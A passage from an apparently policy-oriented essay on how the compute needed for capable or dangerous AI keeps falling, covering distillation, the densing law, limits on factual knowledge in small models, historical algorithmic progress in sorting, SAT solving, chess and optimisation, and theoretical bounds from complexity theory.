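### Finding new methods with small computers

Even a method that works in small training runs may take a lot of compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the total FLOP of the experiments in the original publication and the speed of the hardware used.

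About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, and about half could have been developed with no more total operations than it took to train GPT-2. Nine took a negligible number of operations, because their inventors only had to show that a faster procedure gave the same answer. Several of these nine still needed hundreds of chips or more, because they were ways of spreading one training run over a large cluster.

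Counting innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. Of the two changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total, the larger took far less compute to discover. That was the transformer, whose inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips with a combined peak speed less than half that of one RTX 5090. The Chinchilla study used about 10^23 FLOP, which would take the same card about 16 years at peak speed.

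Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the inventors built on, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with less compute could have made the same discoveries with less, so his figures aren't minimums either. The compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take around 10^24 FLOP, not counting those that need almost none.

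Some people who train large models consider testing at scale the real bottleneck. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might also make small models worse and large ones better, in which case people with small computers would discard it. Byrnes suggests that the error in Kaplan's advice lasted two years partly because it cost little until training runs became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

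More compute can also make a good idea easier to recognise. According to Forethought, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, but in a small run its advantage might be hidden by other differences.

One partial solution is to test an idea at several small sizes and see whether its advantage grows. *ArchSpace* (2026) recommends this for any new network design. Gundlach and colleagues were able to measure the different slopes of LSTMs and transformers this way in three days on eight older data-centre chips. But they already knew which design had proved better, and the method can't detect an advantage that appears only above the sizes tested.

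The need for large tests applies mainly to methods meant for large models. Someone looking for a way to train a capable system on one gaming GPU can test each idea at full size on that GPU. Barnett thinks strict limits on compute might push researchers towards methods that work on so little hardware. We can't tell from his catalogue how well that search would go, because it includes only methods that companies chose for very large models.

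## How small can a capable model be?

Someone with a single gaming card can use distillation instead of training a model from scratch. In distillation, a model small enough to fit in the card's memory (the student) learns from a large model that other people have already trained (the teacher).

### How a small model learns from a large one

In ordinary training, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The computer then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really did come next becomes more likely. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model has reached the last word. Its error there is

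error = −ln q(mat),

where q(mat) is the probability it gave to "mat". The error is zero if the model was certain of "mat" and grows as the probability falls. This treats "rug" and "democracy" as equally wrong.

A teacher's probabilities contain more information. Suppose the teacher gives "mat" 60 percent, "rug" 25 percent and "floor" 15 percent. The student's error is then

error = −Σ p(a) ln q(a),

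where the sum runs over every possible token a, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the student gives these three words 50, 10 and 10 percent, its error is about 1.34. Copying the teacher's probabilities exactly would bring it down to 0.94, the lowest possible value. From one sentence, the student learns that "rug" and "floor" would also have fitted.

When developers train a small model to imitate a larger "teacher", they can combine its error in matching the teacher's predictions with its error in predicting the real text. They can also flatten both models' probabilities so that unlikely words count for more. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that flattening didn't help and that learning from the teacher alone worked about as well as the best mixture.

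This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for their closed models. A student can also learn from text that the teacher writes. To pass on reasoning, a developer typically does the following:

1. Collect problems, preferably with answers that a computer can check.
2. Have the teacher write out its reasoning and an answer to each.
3. Throw away the solutions that are wrong or badly written.
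4. Train the student on the rest, as on any other text.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used solutions from its large reasoning model R1 to train Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba with about 33 billion parameters. According to scores collected by Epoch AI, Alibaba's general-purpose version scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. DeepSeek's version scored 62 percent, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from four months earlier.

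Researchers at Stanford and three other institutions trained a Qwen model of the same size on far fewer examples, only 1,000 problems with reasoning from a Google model. The resulting model, s1, scored 59.6 percent, or 63.6 percent when trained on reasoning from R1 instead. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. The examples probably taught the model to make better use of what it already knew, by reasoning at length before answering, since a thousand are too few to teach it much science.

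A student model trained only on its teacher's solutions gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and one early slip can leave it in a position that none of those solutions covered. Developers therefore also have the student attempt problems itself. At each token of the attempt, the teacher computes its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This gives far more feedback than marking the final answer right or wrong. Alibaba reported in 2025 that, for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, this method worked better than reinforcement learning and took about a tenth of the GPU time.

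### What limits the student

Busbridge and colleagues trained many pairs of teachers and students, with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They found a formula that predicts the student's error to within about 1 percent. In outline, it is

student's error = teacher's error + imitation gap.

The imitation gap shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's own error. In some runs the student did better than its teacher, so the teacher's error is not a strict lower limit on the student's error.

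As a teacher model improves, it becomes harder for the student model to imitate, and beyond some point the student's performance gets worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which can include a difference in size but isn't limited to it. A larger student can benefit from a better teacher.

They also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough text and compute. The reason lies in the usual formula for a model's error:

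error = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. With unlimited text, the D term disappears but the N term remains. A teacher model can help a small model get close to its limit with less text, but that limit depends on the small model's size.

That limit applies to one network design, and a better design would have different constants. Busbridge and colleagues also measured how well models predict web text, which is a poor guide to the kind of improvement DeepSeek got from reasoning. Their formula therefore gives no lower bound on the size of a model that can do science or write computer viruses.

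### The densing law

Another way to study the question is to track how small the models at a given level of performance have become. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, introduced a measure for this called capability density. (The paper later appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*.) Density compares a model with a fixed family of reference models:

density = effective size ÷ actual size.

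The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. Xiao and colleagues calculated it in three steps:

1. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on various amounts of text. They measured how well each one predicted correct answers to test questions, and fitted a curve relating this error to the number of parameters and the amount of text.
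2. These models were too weak to do much better than guessing on the tests themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve relating the error to the test score.
3. For any other model, they worked backwards from its test score to an error, and from the error to a number of parameters, assuming that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens.

MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with 12 billion.

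Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open-weight models on five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. They looked at the models that had the highest density when they came out and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their density:

ln(density) = At + B.

Here t is the number of days since Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, B is the starting level, and A is the rate of growth, about 0.007 a day. Density doubles when At grows by ln 2, or about 0.693, which takes

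0.693 ÷ 0.007 = 99 days,

or 3.3 months. (A more precise value of A, 0.0073, gives 95 days.) At 0.007 a day, density grows about 13-fold a year. This can't go on for very long. After ten years of doubling every 3.3 months, a model that now needs 70 billion parameters would need less than one.

The trend depends on which models were popular. Xiao and colleagues warn that it also depends on tests that developers may have trained their models for. Their team develops the MiniCPM models, some of which are among the densest in the study.

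Distillation explains little of the growth in density that Xiao and colleagues measured. They compared several distilled or pruned models (pruning removes the less useful parts of a network) with the larger models these came from, and only one, Google's Gemma-2-9B, was denser than the original. They suspect that developers hadn't trained the others for long enough.

"Densing Law of LLMs" attributes most of the growth in density, or ability per parameter, to more and better training text. The first Llama models were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest of the first Llamas, with 65 billion parameters, took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion, took about 7.2 × 10^23. The newer model is an eighth of the size and needs much less compute to run, but it took more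 to train. Rising density therefore means that a given ability takes less compute and memory to run, though the compute needed to train it may stay the same.

There is some evidence that the best scores models can reach with a given amount of training compute have nearly stopped rising on some tests. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) grouped thousands of models by the compute used for their first stage of training. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceed. They fitted a curve to these scores for models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The curve stayed nearly the same on four of six tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU), but scores in mathematics kept rising.

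The check could miss slow progress because every period it compares except the first lasts only three months. Methods improving 3-fold a year would improve only about 1.3-fold in that time, which would hardly shift a curve like this one.

### Skills compress, but facts don't

Bojie Li, a researcher at the company Pine AI, argues that density has grown only for some kinds of ability. A skill can take much less space to store than a list of the results it can produce. A table of all products of two three-digit numbers would have 810,000 entries, but the method for long multiplication fits on a page. Better training might lead a model to learn the method, where older training led it to memorize part of the table. But no general method gives the year in which a particular museum opened, so a model has to memorize it. If the year could be anywhere between 1500 and 2025, storing it takes about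 9 bits, however good the training is.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions about facts they can't work out by reasoning. Many are about when a university or journal was founded or a bridge was built. Others require the model to give a named computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li split the questions evenly across seven levels of obscurity and removed 89 that had an ambiguous name or a wrong answer. Each model's score is the share of the remaining questions it answered correctly at each level, averaged over the seven levels.

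Among 93 open-weight models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. To see whether newer models know more for their size, Li took 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

score = b₀ + b₁ log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × months.

The last term is the gain of newer models over older ones of the same size. If the density of facts stored in models had grown at the rate of the densing law, this gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true gain could easily be zero.

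He fitted the same kind of equation to scores that developers had published on other tests:

| Test | Models | Change per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 25 | +0.82 points |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 30 | +0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 points |
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | +0.13 points |

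The tests that need the most reasoning improved fastest, while the two that need only recall hardly changed. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models that had finished only the first stage of training were already close to the best MMLU-Pro scores that later training achieves, but far below the best scores in mathematics and following instructions. Later training seems to add a lot of skill but little knowledge.

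GPQA fits this less well, because scores rose by 2 points a month when Li compared models of the same size but stayed level when Zhang compared models with the same training compute. These results can both be right, because developers have been putting more training compute into small models, which would raise the scores for each size without raising them for each amount of compute. Li also relied on scores chosen by the developers, who may have let newer models reason for longer.

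### How far to trust the test

Li's result is not significantly different from zero, but it is still compatible with some progress. At the top of Li's interval, 0.33 points a month, the number of parameters needed for the same factual knowledge would fall about 1.8-fold a year. That is much slower than 13-fold a year, but would amount to roughly 20-fold in five years. Li's data are strong evidence against the densing law for facts, but they don't rule out storing facts more efficiently.

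Li's choice of questions also favours large models. He sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped a question if a smaller model got it right and a larger one got it wrong. He had reason to suspect that such questions were ambiguous, but dropping them makes size look like a better predictor than it otherwise would. When he left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the fit was almost as good, but this check doesn't correct for how the questions were selected.

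Refusals are another problem, because "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6, and Li thinks this is because the newer model refuses more often. His estimates of individual models' sizes could be too high or too low by a factor of about 3.

Li is the paper's only author, and an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text under his direction. Two outside readers found that the scoring in an earlier version didn't match its description and that the size estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li removed the penalty and published the results under other scoring rules. The flat trend agrees with results on SimpleQA, which other people designed, but only ten models had both a known size and a published SimpleQA score. A repeat of the study by someone else, with new questions, would be useful.

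### Would a person's knowledge fit on a gaming card?

Two studies that Li cites measured how much a language model can memorise. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6. Li puts the range at 2 to 4.

Byrnes's first estimate of what an adult has learned was about 100 billion bits. The number of parameters needed to hold that is

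100 billion ÷ 2 = 50 billion, or 100 billion ÷ 3.6 ≈ 28 billion.

Whether a model of this size fits on an RTX 5090, with its 32 gigabytes, depends on how much memory each parameter takes:

| Capacity | Parameters | At 2 bytes each | At 1 byte each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter | 50 billion | 100 GB | 50 GB | 25 GB |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 28 billion | 56 GB | 28 GB | 14 GB |

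Neither model fits at the usual two bytes per parameter. The smaller one fits at one byte, leaving 4 gigabytes for the text it is processing. At half a byte, both fit in theory, but each parameter then has only 4 bits. If a network stored 3.6 bits of facts in each parameter, almost none of the 4 bits would be spare, so reducing it to this size would probably erase some of the facts.

Storing 100 gigabytes (800 billion bits), Byrnes's later limit, would take 220 to 400 billion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these would fill the memory of four to seven gaming graphics cards. His figures are meant to cover everything a person has learned, including skills, and nobody has measured how many bits per parameter a model can store when it learns skills.

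Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, which reduces computation, but storing facts still takes memory. Among these models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used for each token.

A small model can look facts up instead of memorising them. Disks are much cheaper than memory on a graphics card, and the text of the English Wikipedia fits easily on a phone. One study that Li cites estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, while a program that searches the database needs none. Li lists looking facts up as a weakness of his method, because a model with a search tool could score well without storing the answers.

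A model that looks facts up still needs compute to read them, and enough knowledge to ask the right question and notice a wrong answer. A mathematician who had to look up every definition would struggle to see that two problems were related. Reasoning for longer doesn't make up for missing knowledge either. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning and found that it raised scores by 2.3 points on average, with no gain on the most obscure facts.

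The limit on how many facts a small model can memorise matters more for some abilities than for others. Most of what an AI researcher needs to look up is in published papers and code, and a model could search a copy of them on the same computer. The limit is therefore weak evidence that an automated researcher has to be large. Nobody knows how much background knowledge it would still need in its parameters, but that amount matters more for the minimum model size than the size of an encyclopedia does.

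### From the leading companies to one gaming card

Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one RTX 5090, a top gaming card it prices at under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used two sets of difficult questions, the Artificial Analysis index, and a website where people vote between two models' answers.

On GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent in December 2024. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent in July 2025, when the leading model, Grok 4, had reached 87 percent. A model with 32 billion parameters fits on the card only if each parameter takes up less than a byte of memory, which can reduce accuracy somewhat.

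Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Li's results suggest that it is much longer for factual knowledge. On his trend line, a model with 32 billion parameters would answer about 48 percent of the questions, while GPT-5.5 answered 83 percent. Unless models come to store more facts per parameter, one that fits on a gaming card won't match GPT-5.5's score without looking things up.

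Epoch AI's comparison stops in August 2025, so it doesn't cover the much stronger models of 2026, and there is little evidence since then. The investor Tunguz writes that Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model that runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o on the programming test HumanEval 23 months after GPT-4o came out. He says Gemma has 450 times fewer parameters, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, and HumanEval is an old set of short exercises. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, which is more relevant to danger, but that finding concerned a model far too large for a single GPU.

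### Who pays for the teacher?

The 26-minute training run for s1 started from a finished model that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, Alibaba's training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 140,000 times as much as the 26-minute run. The run also relied on a teacher model that someone else had trained.

Busbridge and colleagues separate the costs of distillation. With the simple rules for counting FLOP, the total is about

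6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T.

N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce its probabilities, and to train the teacher.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1-405B to teach a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens:

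| What the developer has to pay for | Total compute | Time on one RTX 5090 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 7 years |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 130 years |
| All of this and training the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,900 years |

The total rises about 800-fold from the first row to the last. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, training the student directly is always a better use of the compute. Distillation as they studied it therefore doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a level of performance for the first time. It becomes worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

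Because Meta published Llama's parameters, anyone with enough chips can run the model and record its outputs without repeating its training. If they publish those outputs, others can use them to train smaller models without running Llama at all. Companies with closed models can hide the models' reasoning and block customers who collect answers in bulk, but they can't take back what people have already copied. A cap on training compute imposed after the release of a strong teacher model would therefore do less to stop people from building capable small models than one imposed before.

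## Do efficiency gains run out?

The compute needed for any fixed ability has to stop falling eventually, because training a model always takes some arithmetic. Nobody knows where that limit is for language models. But people have been looking for faster ways to do other computing tasks for about 80 years, and the gains ended almost at once for some tasks and have continued for decades for others.

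### A known floor and an unknown one

Sorting is a task with almost no room left. The argument that ten names need at least 22 comparisons works for a list of any length. A list of n names has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so the number of comparisons, k, has to satisfy

k ≥ log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n.

Any method that sorts a million names by comparing pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, can take 500 billion. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and merges them into larger ones, never takes more than 19 million. John von Neumann devised merge sort in 1945, so a method close to the minimum has existed for almost as long as electronic computers.

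*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a blog post by a computational neuroscientist, argues that efficiency gains in AI will taper off as they did in sorting, where the largest gains came early and later methods such as Timsort, from 2002, are only slightly better. But we know that sorting has little room left to improve only because of a proof that sets a minimum number of comparisons, and that proof doesn't cover methods that sort without comparing items. For example, a program can sort a million people by age by counting how many there are of each age.

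Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and nobody knows the minimum number of operations this requires. The usual method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can apply his method to large matrices by repeatedly dividing them into four smaller ones, which takes about n^2.81 multiplications. By 1990 other mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.376, but since then it has fallen only to about 2.371. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers.

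For grids with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion, n^2.371 is about 3 billion, and n² is 100 million. These formulas leave out a constant multiplier, which is enormous for the newest methods. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, know of no program that uses the 1990 method or its successors. The slow progress since 1990 could mean that the exponent is close to its floor or that the next idea is hard to find, and the record is consistent with both.

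### How often algorithms improve

To find out how typical such cases are, Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms (step-by-step methods) by task into 113 families. They included only methods that always give the exact answer, and counted an improvement only if it changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, as Strassen's did.

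The average algorithm family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families barely improved, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. In these fast-improving families, the number of steps in the first algorithm typically grew exponentially with the size of the problem, n, and a later algorithm avoided this. One example is arranging data so that a program can look things up in as few steps as possible. Two discoveries in 1971 replaced exponential growth first with n³ and then with n log n, and Sherry and Thompson found no faster exact method after that.

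Hardware improved smoothly, but algorithms improved in rare, large jumps. The gains were also much bigger for large problems:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The total gain for finding the closest match in a collection, for instance, was 15-fold with 100 items and about 4 million-fold with 100 million items. The transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs is a similar effect.

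Improvements have become less common. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms could not be improved further, that people had found the easy improvements, or that researchers had moved on to approximate methods. If researchers did move on, the survey is weaker evidence about AI, because it excludes approximate methods such as neural network training.

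### Decades of small gains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked instead at practical performance in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as staff scheduling, and machine learning. In many of these fields, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. Progress was fairly smooth over periods of a few years. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three-quarters of the points. Around half of that gain came from hardware.

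The longest run of large gains is in mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send on each route. Hernandez and Brown report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a total gain of 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015, also excluding gains from faster computers.

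*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits this to decades of small improvements to many parts of the programs, not to any single technique. But *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes at least one big jump, a release that was almost ten times as fast as the one before. The speedup came mainly from adding cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers. Ralph Gomory had published the basic idea in 1958, so the programmers were implementing mathematics that was decades old.

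Logic solvers allow a more direct comparison of software and hardware. A solver receives a set of statements about true-or-false variables and has to find values that make them all true, or show that none exist. Engineers use such programs to check chip designs. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on old and new computers, with 200 problems and 15 minutes for each:

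| Three solvers from | Problems solved on a 1999 computer | Problems solved on a 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it, both combinations solved 124 problems. Twenty years of better software therefore helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

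There was a jump here too. In the late 1990s, solvers began to learn a new rule from each dead end so that they wouldn't repeat the same mistake. Donald Knuth has written simple solvers of both kinds. On the 2019 computer, his version without this learning solved 4 problems and his version with it solved 98. (When another program simplified the problems first, the numbers were 45 and 104.)

Some later gains depended on newer hardware. The winner of a 2019 solver contest solved only 77 problems on the old computer, compared with 73 for a solver from 1996. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its programmers had tuned it for modern machines. In the contest results that Grace studied, gains were also larger on harder problems. Solving times fell by 9 percent a year for problems that initially took less than a second, and by 24 percent a year for those that took more than 100 seconds.

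### A chess champion on a home computer

In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* examines how small a computer could have done this with modern software. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* covers the same test in more detail, measuring how well the program Stockfish 8 played when limited to the computation of older machines. Stockfish 8's Elo rating was about 3,400 under tournament conditions and still about 3,000 with the computation of a 1997 home PC. The paper estimates that the program would have matched Kasparov on a PC from 1994. Better methods had saved two to three orders of magnitude of compute. Programs that rely on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow hardware.

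*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tests the opposite case, an old program on a modern machine. When Stockfish 13 played Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, on the same modern machine, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. Stockfish 13 on a 2020 PC was rated 1,215 points above Rebel on a 1994 PC. Running Rebel on modern hardware closed only 274 points of that gap.

A program that could beat Kasparov on a 1994 PC was therefore possible in 1994, but nobody knew how to write it, and finding it may have required faster computers. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that programmers always have plenty of decent ideas, and that better hardware lets them test more of them. Stockfish's developers, for example, test proposed changes in thousands of games. If this is typical, a cap on research compute would slow improvements in software, even those that end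 up running on small machines.

### Which gains have a ceiling?

Some of the ways to make language models cheaper have an obvious limit. The 40 percent and four-fifths in this table are only illustrations:

| Improvement | What stops it | Most that could be left |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips busy | 100 percent of peak speed | 2.5× for a run at 40 percent |
| Shorter number formats | One bit per number | 16× less memory than 16-bit numbers |
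| Removing useless training text | No useless text left | 5× if four-fifths of the text is useless |

The first two save time or memory but don't reduce the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that tuning a program for particular chips might make it 20 times as fast as a careless first version. Many months later, once programmers have found the easy savings, perhaps another factor of 3 would remain.

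Training data can still improve after the useless text is removed, because people or AI systems can write new text designed for teaching. A good textbook explains a subject in far fewer words than a thousand filtered web pages that mention it. Nobody knows how much compute ideal text would save, but a model would still have to get enough information to learn what it needs.

Methods for learning from less text are not known to be near a limit. FineWeb contains about 50,000 times as many words as a college student has encountered, while the best method so far for small text collections reduces the text needed by a factor of about 13. Readers of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* made a similar point, and one argued that people are proof that better learning methods exist. The post's author replied that evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, but admitted that the section on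 algorithms was the weakest part of the argument. The human genome is also too small for evolution to have supplied most of what an adult knows. However, methods that reduce the text needed don't always reduce the compute needed.

New network designs have no known ceiling either. Researchers can fit a curve that predicts how far one design will improve with more compute, as they did for the LSTM, but the curve doesn't predict how good the next design could be.

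AI systems that do research wouldn't change the minimum compute, but they could help people get close to it sooner. In July 2026, Epoch AI published a report arguing that limits on how much AI research can happen in parallel could delay explosive progress, even after that research is automated.

### Early ceilings or endless improvements?

Byrnes describes a dispute about machine learning that predates language models. One view is that people working on a method soon get close to the best efficiency it allows with their data and hardware, and that further large gains require a new paradigm. Byrnes leans towards this view, which he loosely associates with Paul Christiano. The other view is that any method leaves room for a huge number of improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together increase efficiency by orders of magnitude.

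Byrnes's evidence is his estimate that, apart from the transformer and its correct settings, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He doesn't think this is very strong evidence, and says the history of image classifiers might look different. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, but that includes gains from several new network designs, so it could support either side.

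Mixed-integer programming is the best example for the rival view, because its gains kept multiplying for more than twenty years, but it is probably an unusually favourable case. Grace notes that the field attracted attention because it had improved so much, and Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with greater measured progress. The number of possible plans these programs search through also grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so a clever shortcut can skip nearly all of the work. Language models may not offer shortcuts on that scale.

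Small gains can be common even if they don't account for most of the progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun's track for medium-sized networks, most records beat the previous one by a modest factor. Gundlach takes this as support for a "great-algorithms view", in which a few big advances matter most. He expects progress in the contest to stop eventually, but thinks training could become several orders of magnitude more efficient before then, especially if people can make larger changes to the design.

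The two sides may also disagree about what counts as the same method. If adding cutting planes to a solver created a new paradigm, then mixed-integer programming fits Byrnes's view too. His view would be easier to test if he said in advance which changes count as new paradigms. Whether gains come from new paradigms or from improving old ones doesn't affect the minimum compute, but it matters a great deal for forecasts. People can extrapolate a long series of small gains, whereas a new paradigm could cut the compute needed a thousandfold with little warning. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need so little compute that researchers could test ideas quickly and get near its ceiling soon after discovering it.

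### What would a plateau look like?

If gains were running out, the least compute needed to match an old model would stop falling even though people kept trying to reduce it. Small models showed no sign of this in early 2026. The time needed to match GPT-2 with nanochat fell by a third between January and March, and Gundlach found that progress in the speedrun had recently accelerated.

It is harder to tell whether efficiency gains are running out for the largest models. GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch AI's capability index in September 2026, with 166 points, but larger training runs could raise the top score even if methods stopped improving, and developers rarely publish how much compute they use. The closest thing to a plateau is Zhang and colleagues' finding that the best scores for a given amount of training compute hardly changed on four of six tests, though the periods they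 compared were mostly too short to rule out steady progress.

A test can also leave little room for higher scores while methods are still improving. On Fichte and colleagues' 2019 computer, a solver from 2008 solved 178 of the 200 problems and the best solver from 2019 solved 195. That left only five problems for any later solver to gain, so the apparent slowdown may reflect the limits of the test.

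Efficiency gains can resume even after a real pause. Better algorithms made linear programming (mixed-integer programming without the whole-number rule) about 3,300 times faster before 2004. It then hardly improved until 2011, according to figures that Grace cites, but more recently researchers have made progress by using GPUs. In 2013, Grace also reported steeply diminishing gains in the accuracy of machine learning. One researcher she cites thought that software for transcribing conversations was approaching a minimum error rate of 20 to 50 percent. Neural networks soon did much better than that, and by 2017 AI Impacts had updated its summary of her study to note that progress in machine learning had sped up.

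## What limits do information theory and physics set?

Trends show how fast the compute needed for dangerous AI is falling, but only a proof could rule out a fall below a given level. Mathematicians have proved many results about the shortest and fastest possible programs, and physicists have studied the minimum energy that computation needs. Neither field has produced a useful lower bound on the compute for dangerous AI, and some of the mathematical results explain why one is so hard to prove.

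### The shortest program and the fastest

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it contains no pattern that would make a program shorter.

No program can work out the complexity of every text. Suppose somebody wrote one that was a million bits long. They could add a few lines that go through all possible texts in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. The combined program would be only slightly longer than a million bits, but it would print a text that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

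There is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest one that can do a task, although writing a program proves that one of that length exists. This doesn't rule out proofs for particular tasks, such as sorting. Limiting the running time would also make the problem solvable in principle, because someone could run every program up to a given length for the allowed number of steps and see which ones passed a test. But there are about 10^301 possible 1,000-bit programs, and today's AI models take up billions of bits. The search would also need a test that reliably recognised the ability being sought.

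Similarly, no method can find the fastest program for every task, because some tasks don't have one. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some tasks, any program that takes t steps can be replaced by one that takes at most about log t steps on all large enough inputs. The new program can be sped up in the same way, and so on forever.

But Blum constructed these tasks for his proof, and they don't resemble anything people want done. His theorem also allows each faster program to be slower on small inputs. Any real job involves a limited number of inputs of limited size, and FLOP come in whole numbers, so some program does the job with the fewest FLOP. Human-level work therefore has a minimum compute requirement, even if nobody can calculate it.

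### Powerful predictors have to be complex

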